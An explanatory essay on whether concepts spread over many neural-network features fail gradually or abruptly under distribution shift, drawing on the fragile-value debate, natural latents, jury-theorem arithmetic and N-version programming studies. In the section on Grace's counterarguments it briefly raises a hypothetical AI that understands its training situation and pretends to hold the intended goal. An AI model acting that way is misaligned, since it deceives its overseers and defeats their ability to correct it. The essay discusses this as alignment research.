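# Do concepts spread over many features fail gradually or all at once when conditions change?

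## Distributed representations, distribution shift and two ways to fail

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, joined by connections of varying strength, that learns a task from examples. It encodes most concepts, such as "cat" or "tumour", as patterns over many units, each of which also helps to encode other concepts. These patterns are called distributed representations. Since the 1980s, researchers have held that they make a network do slightly worse, instead of breaking down, when it loses a few units or its input is slightly blurred.

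Networks in use may also receive inputs that differ from their training data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, an ecologist moves a camera to a different valley, or someone alters an image on purpose. Any such difference is a distribution shift, or shift for short. Whether a concept spread over many features fails gradually or all at once under a shift depends heavily on what one means by "spread", "shift" and "fail".

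### How a classifier decides

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. An image reaches it as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and layer after layer of units combines those numbers into new ones. The activity of all the units in a layer is again a list of numbers. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, treats that list as a single vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from the input and uses as evidence, for instance how much fur an image contains. It often corresponds to a direction in this space and to no unit in particular. (A layer can even hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.)

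The last step is simple arithmetic. The network multiplies each feature by a weight, positive for evidence in favour and negative for evidence against, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the features, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the decision. In one experiment in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021), a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even by the sign of its single output. With more than two classes, the network computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

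### Local and distributed codes

The standard contrast between local and distributed codes for concepts goes back to *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. A local code uses a separate unit for each thing, while a distributed code represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which helps represent many things.

Their smallest example is a toy language of three-letter strings made of w or l, then i or e, then g or r. Only *wig* and *leg* are words. A decision unit compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and has to switch on for words and stay off for non-words. It can't do this with one input unit per letter, because *wig* and *leg* together contain the same letters as the non-words *weg* and *lig*. Any choice of weights therefore gives the two pairs the same total, and no threshold can separate them. A local code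 solves the problem with one unit for each word. A distributed code can also solve it, with units for the pairs *wi* and *le* and another for the final r. With weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of one half, *wig* scores 1, while *weg* and *wir* both score 0.

The chapter's larger example links the spelling of a word to its meaning. In the local version, the letters c, a, t activate a "cat" unit, which activates the features of a cat's meaning. In the distributed version, each middle unit responds to a whole set of words, such as all those with a certain beginning, and supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. A feature switches on only if all the active middle units support it. The chance that a wrong feature slips through is

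f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1)]^u

where p is the share of words that have the feature, w the number of words in each set and u the number of middle units that a word activates. If one word in a hundred has the feature and ten units are active, sets of 20 words give a false alarm about 2.5 times in a hundred million, and sets of 80 words about once in 400. Vague units can thus add up to a precise code. The exponent u multiplies the units' separate chances of error together, which is legitimate only if those errors are independent.

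Hinton and colleagues then built a network of this type with 20 middle units and trained it on 20 words until it was right 99.9% of the time. When they removed one middle unit, the error rate typically rose a little for several words, and no single word was lost entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times. In 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word, because the meaning units reinforce one another and settle into the nearest familiar pattern. They compared this to a form of brain damage in which a patient reads "peach" aloud as "apricot". The failure rate therefore rose only slightly, but in most failures the network replaced one word's whole meaning with another's.

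The three researchers concluded from results like these that, in general, performance degrades gracefully, both when a network is damaged and when its input deteriorates. An even smaller network of theirs shows why. It links the look of a rose, coded as plus and minus ones on four units, to its smell, coded on four others. Each look unit contributes 0.25 to each smell unit in the right direction, for a total of 1. Erasing one look unit lowers the total to 0.75, which still has the correct sign. Reversing a look unit does more damage, lowering the total to 0.5. Reversing two lowers it to zero, and reversing three makes the network produce the opposite of the right pattern. Hinton and his co-authors attached a similar condition to their claim about memory, saying that errors in a cue are not fatal unless they make it point to the wrong memory.

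Later statements often omit the condition. The textbook chapter *Parallel Distributed Processing* describes a decline in performance that grows with the level of interference, and says that networks tend to cope with noisy input. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines graceful degradation as a gradual decrease in performance "as the number of failures increases, without abrupt collapse", and states that a distributed representation ensures it. The failures in that definition are dead units and the inputs don't change, so neither the definition nor the theorem that follows it covers distribution shift.

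### Many units, many features, many cues

The word "distributed" can refer to three kinds of redundancy. A network may use many units to represent one concept, compute many different features as evidence for it, or base that evidence on many cues, which are separate properties of the input such as shape, texture or background.

Resistance to damage requires only that many units represent each item. Losing one unit then has little effect, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains. Networks have a lot of this redundancy. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), a simple classifier that used a random fifth of one layer's units came within 5% of the accuracy of one that used them all.

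A layer with many units may still represent few features, though. Doimo and colleagues examined final layers of 512 to 1,024 units and found that their activity varied along only about 2 dimensions for the digit task, 12 for photographs in ten classes and 14 for photographs in a hundred classes. The units had split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. Averaging over these groups removes the noise but does not correct a mistake that they all share.

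A concept spread over many features can still depend on a single cue. Imagine a network that identifies bobcats by their coats. It computes one feature for the density of spots, another for their contrast and a third for the colour of the fur, and spreads all three over a thousand units. An engineer could delete hundreds of those units without much harm. But an infrared camera at night changes how the coat looks, which changes all three features and all thousand units. The bobcat's outline would be a second cue. It would still be recognisable in infrared, though a bush in front of the animal might hide it.

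Trained networks sometimes rely on a small number of poor cues. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists examples from earlier research: image texture, background artefacts, rare words in a text, and rules of thumb in medical data. These cues predict the label on average but have no causal connection to it. A decision rule based on such a cue is called a shortcut.

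### Five kinds of change

The protection each kind of redundancy gives depends on the change. The five changes below are ordered from those unrelated to the system's weaknesses to those found by searching for its weaknesses.

1. Random noise, such as grain from a camera sensor. Nothing about the network influences it, and its effects on different features tend to cancel.
2. A natural change of setting. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, mention a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital with different patients and equipment. Nobody chooses such a change in order to cause errors, but it can alter many properties of the input together.
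3. The reversal of a cue. In the set-up of *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), every input has a label and an irrelevant attribute, and the two go together in the training data. The test data weaken or invert that link. The change targets one cue, without regard to how the network handles any individual input.
4. A deliberate attack. Someone looks for a slight alteration of a particular input that makes the network err while a person's judgement stays the same. The result is an adversarial example.
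5. Search for the input that scores highest. An optimising process looks for whatever the network rates best, for instance when developers train one system to produce outputs that a second system will approve. Unlike an attacker, the search need not stay close to any real example, and nobody has to intend harm. If the network greatly overrates some strange input, the search will tend to find it.

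*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that random noise must be much larger than the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision. If the boundary between two classes is not too curved, the noise has to be about √d times as large, where d is the number of values in the input. For a colour image 224 pixels square, which has 150,528 values, that factor is nearly 390. Someone who can choose the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions faces a factor of only √(d/m), or about 12 for the same image when m is 1,000. A network's stability under random noise is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour under attack.

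### Graceful and abrupt failure

The natural way to describe a failure is to plot accuracy against the severity of the shift. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) use "robustness curves" to analyse the effect of noise within and between data sets. Failure is *graceful* if accuracy falls in proportion to severity and does not collapse on any large group of inputs at once. It is *abrupt* if accuracy collapses over a small increase in severity, or all at once on a whole class of inputs.

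As an input degrades, a model's scores can drift steadily while its answer stays the same and then suddenly becomes wrong. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a change can flip the label only if the movement of the winning score plus the largest movement of any rival score is at least the margin, the gap between the top two scores. Suppose "cat" scores 3.0 and "dog" 2.6, and thickening fog slowly lowers the "cat" score and raises the "dog" score at the same rate. The answer remains "cat" until each score has moved by 0.2, and then it changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect in the growth of AI models, where a pass mark can make smooth progress in an underlying score look like a sudden jump.

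Each decision flips abruptly, so accuracy can fall smoothly only if different inputs flip at different severities. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of shift at graded strengths, and recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier got it wrong. Under snow, the failure points were spread out and errors accumulated gradually. Under a cartoon style, most of them fell around strength 1.5. *CNS-Bench* tentatively attributes this to "comic book" being one of the available classes, so many images may have been misclassified as comic books at about the same strength. Under a painting style, the pattern depended on the network, with DeiT3 failing gradually and ConvNeXt failing sharply at 1.5.

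How abruptly accuracy falls is also distinct from how high it is. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, compared people with 18 networks on the same picture-sorting task under 12 families of distortion. They used the pattern of confusions to infer how each trades accuracy against the information it retains, and took the curvature of that trade-off as a sign of abruptness. Four families of networks had 1.3 to 2.2 times the human curvature, and networks built on small local patches had almost 29 times. Vision transformers, a newer design, did not differ from people. CLIP, another network, matched people in accuracy but still had higher curvature. Curvature is an indirect measure, however, and higher curvature went with more sudden losses of accuracy under noise but less sudden losses under distortions that manipulate the image in other ways. All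 these networks use distributed representations, so distribution alone cannot determine how abruptly accuracy falls.

Average accuracy can also make an abrupt failure look gradual. Suppose a network misclassifies every night-time image, and the share of such images rises steadily from zero to 30% over a season. Average accuracy then falls in a straight line, even though the network failed on the whole group from the first night. This is why the definition of abrupt failure mentions classes of inputs as well as the curve. To reveal such failures, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network performs worst. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Rebalancing the training data raised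 it to 80.8%.

Groups of this sort can be large, and nobody may have labelled them in advance. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to read chest X-rays and tested them on images from a hospital system outside the training data. Overall, models that did better on familiar images also did better on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, about three-quarters, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar images tended to do worse. The researchers had searched for a subset with this property, which makes finding one less surprising, but they checked the result on models that had played no part in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The overall correlation hid this reversal, although a negative correlation across models doesn't show that any model failed completely on the subset.

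## The argument that many weak features protect a concept at its edges

Hinton and colleagues removed a unit from a network and found that its answers got only slightly worse. A common argument extends that result from damaged networks to unusual inputs. It has four steps:

1. A learned concept rests on many features, each of which is weak evidence on its own.
2. The concept can do without any one of them. If a single feature fails, the others keep the score on the correct side of the threshold.
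3. An unusual input disables only some of the features.
4. Therefore the concept survives an unusual input, or at worst weakens slowly as inputs become stranger.

Step 3 contains the independence assumption that, given the true answer, one feature's error gives no information about whether another will err. Steps 1 and 2 don't support this assumption. Suppose a concept depends on a hundred features, each of which fails on a tenth of unusual inputs. Every unusual input might disable about ten features, leaving the other ninety to determine the answer. Or one unusual input in ten might disable all hundred at once, as an infrared camera does to the bobcat's coat features, making the concept useless on that input. Testing the features one at a time would give the same failure rate in both cases.

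The conclusion also depends on how features fail. A reversed feature does more damage than an inactive one, as in the small network that linked a rose's look to its smell.

Step 3 is more plausible for random noise than for a search for high scores. An input scores too high when many features err in the same direction, and a search for high scores tends to find such inputs. The longest-running debate about the argument concerns such searches because the debate grew out of a question about AI systems that pursue goals.

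### Is human value fragile?

A system that acts on people's behalf needs some representation of what people want. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that leaving out one component of human values can be enough to lose everything. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it lives inside its own illusions. A third has every value except concern for subjective experience, and it makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this serious, but not that every omission would be.

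*Complexity of value*, an Alignment Forum article, compares value to a telephone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. A telephone number is close to the opposite of a distributed representation, since every digit is necessary. A classifier adds up its evidence, whereas value in the article's examples behaves more like a product, which is zero if any one of its factors is zero.

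Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that such examples show only what happens when a component drops to zero, and imply little about the smaller errors one would expect from a system that has learned from a lot of data. Both claims could be true of the product. Setting one factor to zero makes the total zero, while lowering each of the ten factors by 1% lowers the total by just under 10%.

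Grace's main example is the human face. Programs that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose, even though faces could be called fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks typical. On a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, Grace found almost none with strange anatomy, apart from one face made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as an adult listing human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspects that in 2009 the plan seemed closer to writing values down by hand, and that people kept the conclusion that values are fragile after the method had changed.

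The portraits are good evidence for the first step of the argument, that training picks up a great many features, including some that nobody would think to list. They are much weaker evidence about edge cases, because the program is meant to produce faces typical of its training photographs. Grace also names two things that could make the error large. A finite set of examples leaves the learned function imperfect, and training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal, when its real goal could be almost anything.

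### Whose measure of similarity?

An earlier version of Grace's argument led to a long online exchange between two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah. Wentworth pointed out that calling an error "small" presupposes a way to measure distance. Two descriptions of a good future might seem nearly identical to a person but be far apart in a network's representation, or the reverse, and nobody knows how to write down the human measure. Shah answered that learning supplies the measure, since trained networks recognise objects and speech well even though any simple hand-written rule for doing so would also be fragile. Wentworth denied that this was the same achievement, because a network can predict images very well and still group them differently from people. He argued that safety requires whatever the network treats as similar to seem similar to a human too.

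Shah and Wentworth partly agreed. Shah granted that image collections contain too little information to teach human concepts, but expected that a network with richer data, including touch, sound and interaction with objects, would acquire roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth accepted this for trees but not for values. Trees are clusters of things in the physical world, and the concept of a tree is useful to a system that predicts the world, but the system could predict just as well without attributing values to anything. People also agree far more about trees than about values.

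Shah and Wentworth were applying different standards: Shah was forecasting what networks would probably learn, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee. Wentworth argued that an engineer designing the world's largest bridge runs simulations rather than just extrapolating from smaller bridges. The argument from many features can at best support a forecast, unless someone also checks that the features fail independently.

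### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Other critics objected that Grace's example tests the wrong ability. A portrait generator samples from the range of faces it has learned, whereas a learned representation of value would rank possible outcomes so that a system could search for the best one. They argued that the fair comparison is with the image that a face detector rates as most face-like. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of a network, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns.

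One defender pointed out that setting such a generator's random inputs to zero gives its most probable output, which is an ordinary face. The critics replied that the most probable output isn't the one with the highest score. Someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable essay, which under a language model may be one word repeated over and over.

Other defenders said the objection missed the purpose of the example, which was to show that networks can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything essential. Grace had not claimed that face detectors withstand a determined search. This is a fair reading of Grace, but it doesn't answer the objection. A network may have learned every feature of a face and still give its top score to an absurd image that triggers all of them. Even if the features err independently across ordinary photographs, they won't in the images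 a search returns, because the search selects for errors that coincide, including combinations that would almost never occur by chance.

A possible compromise is to reward both a high score and typicality, as some image generators do. Critics conceded that this works for faces, which are common in the training data. They doubted that it would work for planning, partly because they expected most good futures to look strange by present standards, so a preference for typicality would exclude them.

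Some critics also argued that a capable system could understand human values and still not care about them. That problem concerns the system's goals, so it would remain no matter how the system represents concepts.

### How hard the system optimises

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought both sides were debating an incomplete question. Fragility measures sensitivity, so it depends on which errors are considered and on the process that turns them into outcomes. The same flawed representation might do great harm in a system that always pursues the highest-scoring option, but little harm in a milder system such as a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the better options.

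Turner also cited a bound on the harm, which is easiest to see for a single choice. Let u be the true value of an outcome and v the learned estimate, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every possible outcome. If w* is the truly best outcome and w′ is the one with the highest learned score, then

u(w′) ≥ v(w′) − ε ≥ v(w*) − ε ≥ u(w*) − 2ε

If the estimate of value is never wrong by more than ε, the system loses at most 2ε however hard it searches, so value is not fragile under extreme optimisation. But training only makes an estimate accurate on average, over inputs like the training examples. The optimists' evidence about typical errors therefore doesn't establish the limit on the worst error that the bound requires. Wentworth suggested a partial solution. Near the best outcome, value may change steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, and an error does little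 damage if the system can only move in directions where value hardly changes.

In the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Carlsmith describes what could happen without such a limit. The true value and a slightly wrong estimate of it may be closely correlated over a restricted set of options. A more powerful search covers a much larger space, in which the correlation may disappear. The option with the highest estimate would then be no better, on average, than one picked at random. Since a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to anybody, the result would be close to worthless. This mechanism is usually called "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

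Carlsmith notes Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather special omissions, but also quotes Yudkowsky's broader claim that he expects value to fall off rapidly as one begins to mutate an exact thousand-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. Carlsmith thinks the general argument is not airtight, since its supporters still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

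Carlsmith tests this reasoning by applying it to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future that repeats the best experience forever, which Yudkowsky considers empty. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday cases, but at the extreme one wants a universe full of bliss and the other would accept an empty one. If every small difference were ruinous, most people would have to regard one another's ideal futures as nearly worthless. Carlsmith thinks many of those futures would be far better than that, and suggests that wherever the argument fails for humans, it may fail for some AI systems too.

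By 2024 the dispute had narrowed. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis (2024) judged that AI systems had become less likely to fail by leaving one thing out. Image generators don't leave out nostrils, and language models put English adjectives in the conventional order (opinion, size, colour), although nobody programmed that rule into them. But Davis argued that a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs still isn't safe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

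Davis traced the disagreement to a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected learned functions to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that the system treats as typical but labels wrongly, and did not think any feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a larger network with more data could learn to classify all the altered versions of an image correctly, if its training included them. Davis read later experiments with adversarial examples as a hint that Christiano might be right. A reader objected that such training needs someone to specify which alterations are possible and to supply the correct labels. That is feasible for small changes to photographs but not for a system that may rearrange anything in the world, so success with images would be little evidence about values.

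### Natural latents, the formal version

Wentworth later looked for the guarantee that the exchange with Shah had lacked. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observations X₁, …, Xₙ but may explain them with different concepts. Each concept is a latent, a quantity that an agent infers rather than observes directly. They show that Alice can be sure her latent Λ is a function of Bob's only if Λ meets two conditions.

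The redundancy condition requires that each observation alone be enough to determine the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ)

Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame shows the frame's colour, for instance. In the approximate version, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about the latent Λ that remains after one observation Xᵢ. The mediation condition requires the observations to be independent of one another once the latent is known. Rolls of a loaded die, for example, are independent given how the die is loaded. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry no information about those in another.

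The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, which means that any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through it. Alice's latent can be recovered from either observation, so it is shared information, and Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it can be recovered from each observation alone, so no condition weaker than redundancy is enough.

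This is the most formal version of the optimistic case, and its conditions match those of the informal argument. Redundancy is a strong form of step 2. An earlier version of the theory required only that the latent survive the loss of any one observation. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a post on the method, uses the stronger rule that one observation should be about as informative as all of them. Mediation corresponds to the independence assumption, but is an explicit condition that someone has to check.

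Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. The theory is also hard to apply to a distribution shift. Under exact redundancy, all the functions fᵢ agree with probability 1, but in the edge cases at issue, some features fail while others still work, so the functions disagree. The exact theory gives such inputs a probability of zero, so it can't be used to decide which feature to trust.

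The approximate version allows disagreement, but averages it over all inputs. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same again. The two batches give different results just under 2% of the time if every bias is equally likely, but about half the time if the coin is fair. The result is therefore almost perfectly redundant on average, but at the boundary between the two answers, where the coin is fair, one batch barely helps predict the other.

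The theorem also assumes that the agents make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post on the theory, raises the possibility that the guarantee fails when their predictions match only approximately. In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, one participant confirmed that the theorem is still not robust to such differences, though a variant of the theory partly avoids the problem. Another observed that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining.

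Another 2024 post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, does bear on shifts. According to its theorem, a latent that stays natural over a mixture of distributions, whatever their weights, is also approximately natural within each distribution. A concept that passed this test on records from twenty hospitals would hold in each of them. The theorem does not cover a twenty-first hospital whose data don't match any mixture of data from the first twenty.

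Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a few examples, and engineers can graft parts of one neural network onto another. Sceptics answer that networks converge because they learn from similar data with similar methods. If so, the networks may also share mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears.

### What each side expects experiments to show

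Optimists and pessimists both expect high accuracy on familiar inputs, so a good score on an ordinary test set isn't evidence for either view over the other. They predict different results in other experiments.

| Experiment | If many features protect the concept | If common causes or search defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Make a shift more severe in small steps | Errors build up slowly, on different inputs at different severities | Accuracy collapses over a small step or on a whole class of inputs |
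| Record which features err on each unusual input | Errors coincide about as often as chance predicts | Many features err on the same inputs |
| Search for the input with the highest score | People recognise a good example of the concept | People see nonsense or a trick |
| Enlarge the network and train it on altered inputs | Only changes that would also alter a person's judgement still fool it | Searches keep finding new errors that no person would make |

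The results could be mixed. A network could degrade gradually in fog and still give its highest "cat" score to a patch of static. This would fit Turner's view that fragility depends on how hard a system optimises, and it would not contradict Grace's claim about what networks learn.

Grace expects that if small errors are harmless, people who train systems to share human goals should mostly get what they trained for, and should find few terrible value systems close to their own. A critic of the face example made a prediction that would be much easier to test. Suppose someone trained an image generator on photographs of everything except faces, then used a face detector to steer it towards producing a face. The critic expected good faces to be very difficult or impossible to get this way, and most attempts to look nightmarish.

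## What independence buys, and how often errors are independent

Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much a network gains when its features err independently. The same arithmetic shows that small correlations between those errors remove most of the gain, and that independence can make a collapse steeper.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each juror is right with probability p, independently of the others. As the jury grows, its chance of being right rises toward certainty if p is above one half and falls if p is below one half.

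To see why, take a jury of 2m − 1 people and add two more. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the others split m to m − 1. If the wrong side leads by one vote, two correct newcomers overturn it. If the right side leads by one, two mistaken newcomers overturn that. Each split can arise in the same number of ways, C, so the chance of a correct verdict changes by

C·pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵐ·p² − C·pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹·(1 − p)² = C·pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ·(2p − 1)

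This is positive exactly when p is above one half. If three jurors are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time.

If each feature outputs +1 or −1 and all the weights are equal, the features are combined by majority vote, like the votes of jurors. Suppose a network detects cats with 101 such features, each right on 60% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 98% of inputs.

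### What a small correlation costs

On a typical input, about 60% of the features are right, but the share varies from one input to the next. The network errs when the share drops below half, so its reliability depends on how much the share varies. For n features, each with variance σ² and each pair with correlation r, the variance of the average is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²·[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

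The first bracket adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Independent features would give σ²/n, so the correlated features are only as good at averaging out errors as a smaller number of independent ones. That number is the effective number of features:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is positive, the effective number of features cannot exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, the 101 features have an effective number of about 9, and a million would have just under 10. If the share of correct features follows a bell curve, the majority of the 101 is right about 73% of the time, the same as for nine independent features. Adding features without limit would raise that only to about 74%.

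Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any single pair, halves the effective number of features to about 50 and lowers the majority's accuracy to about 93%. Slightly negative correlations have the opposite effect. At −0.005, the 101 features would be equivalent to 202 independent ones. But 101 features can't all disagree strongly with one another, and their average correlation can't go below −0.01.

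### Past the halfway point

Suppose a shift makes every feature less accurate. In the second column below, the features still err independently, and in the third, the errors of each pair still have a correlation of 0.1.

| Each feature is right | Majority of 101, independent | Majority of 101, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 73% |
| 55% | 84% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | 38% |
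| 40% | 2% | 27% |

The independent features do better at the start and far worse at the end. As the accuracy of each feature falls from 55% to 45%, the accuracy of their majority vote falls by 68 percentage points, compared with 24 for the correlated features. Around the midpoint, each point of feature accuracy lost lowers the independent majority's accuracy by about 8 points, and this slope grows with the square root of the number of features. With 10,001 independent features, the majority would be right about 98% of the time if each feature was right 51% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each was right 49% of the time.

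Independence therefore delays a collapse and makes it steeper. If a shift slowly weakens every feature, a large pool of independent features stays accurate until the average feature is close to chance, and then its accuracy drops sharply over a small increase in severity. This is an abrupt failure in the sense used here, whereas the single feature fails gradually, falling from 60% to 40% in step with the shift.

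A majority vote of the features does worse than guessing only if the features become misleading, as they can when a cue reverses. Fog or sensor noise that only destroys the evidence lowers each feature's accuracy to 50%, so the network's accuracy also falls to 50%.

A concept can also fail while some of its features still work. Suppose that 40 of the 101 features are right 70% of the time on the new inputs, while the shift lowers the other 61 to 35%. The 40 good features alone would give the right answer more than 99% of the time. All 101 together are right only about 40% of the time, because the average feature is now slightly worse than chance and the network has no way to pick out the reliable ones.

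### One cause that disables every feature

So far every input has been equally likely to mislead a given feature. A common cause, such as the switch to an infrared camera, concentrates the errors on certain inputs. Suppose it makes every feature wrong on a fraction c of inputs, and that the features err independently on the rest. If A is the majority's accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = (1 − c)·A ≤ 1 − c

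Adding features can push A towards 1 but can't change c. When c is 5%, the 101 features are right about 93% of the time, and adding more can't raise that above 95%. If the common cause only makes the network guess, half of the affected answers will be right and the limit rises to 97.5%. In both cases, the errors that more features can't remove all fall on one class of inputs.

You can't tell how large such a class is from the average correlation between pairs of features. Take the same 101 features, each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. In the bell-curve version above, the majority was right 73% of the time, because the number of wrong features varies gradually across inputs and exceeds half on about a quarter of them. But suppose instead that a common cause makes every feature wrong on 6.25% of inputs, and that on the rest the features are independent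 and each right 64% of the time. Each feature's overall accuracy and the correlation between pairs are exactly the same as before, yet the majority is right about 94% of the time, because it rarely fails outside that 6.25%. The effective number is about 9 in both versions, so it is a guide to how much an average varies but can be a poor guide to how often a vote goes wrong.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that when three or more models answer the same questions, their individual error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. So an engineer has to count the joint failures directly.

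### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of whether errors are independent comes from software engineering. Designers of safety-critical systems hoped to make them more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions' outputs are combined by vote. The calculations behind this method multiplied the versions' failure rates, which assumes that the versions fail independently.

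In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for an anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the task, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

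Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If each program had failed independently at its own rate, there would have been about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some programs' failures were much more strongly linked than the totals show. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a particular California program failed on every one of them, although the California program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures in the whole experiment would have been less than one.

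Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle they form at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases on a machine with limited precision. This fault rarely made two of the four programs fail on the same input (eight times in all), so programs can share a flaw in reasoning without making the same errors.

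Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They claimed only that voting may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no feasible amount of testing can show that versions fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Interest in the method has revived now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post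 on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Why should people who never spoke to each other make errors on the same inputs? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, answer with a function θ(x), the share of all programmers whose program would get input x wrong. Suppose that someone picks two programs at random. On a given input, the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

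P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25% because they share the condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

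Reliable programs can still be far from independent if their rare failures concentrate on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical population of programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, where no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. If the failures were independent, a vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 programs to reach that rate.

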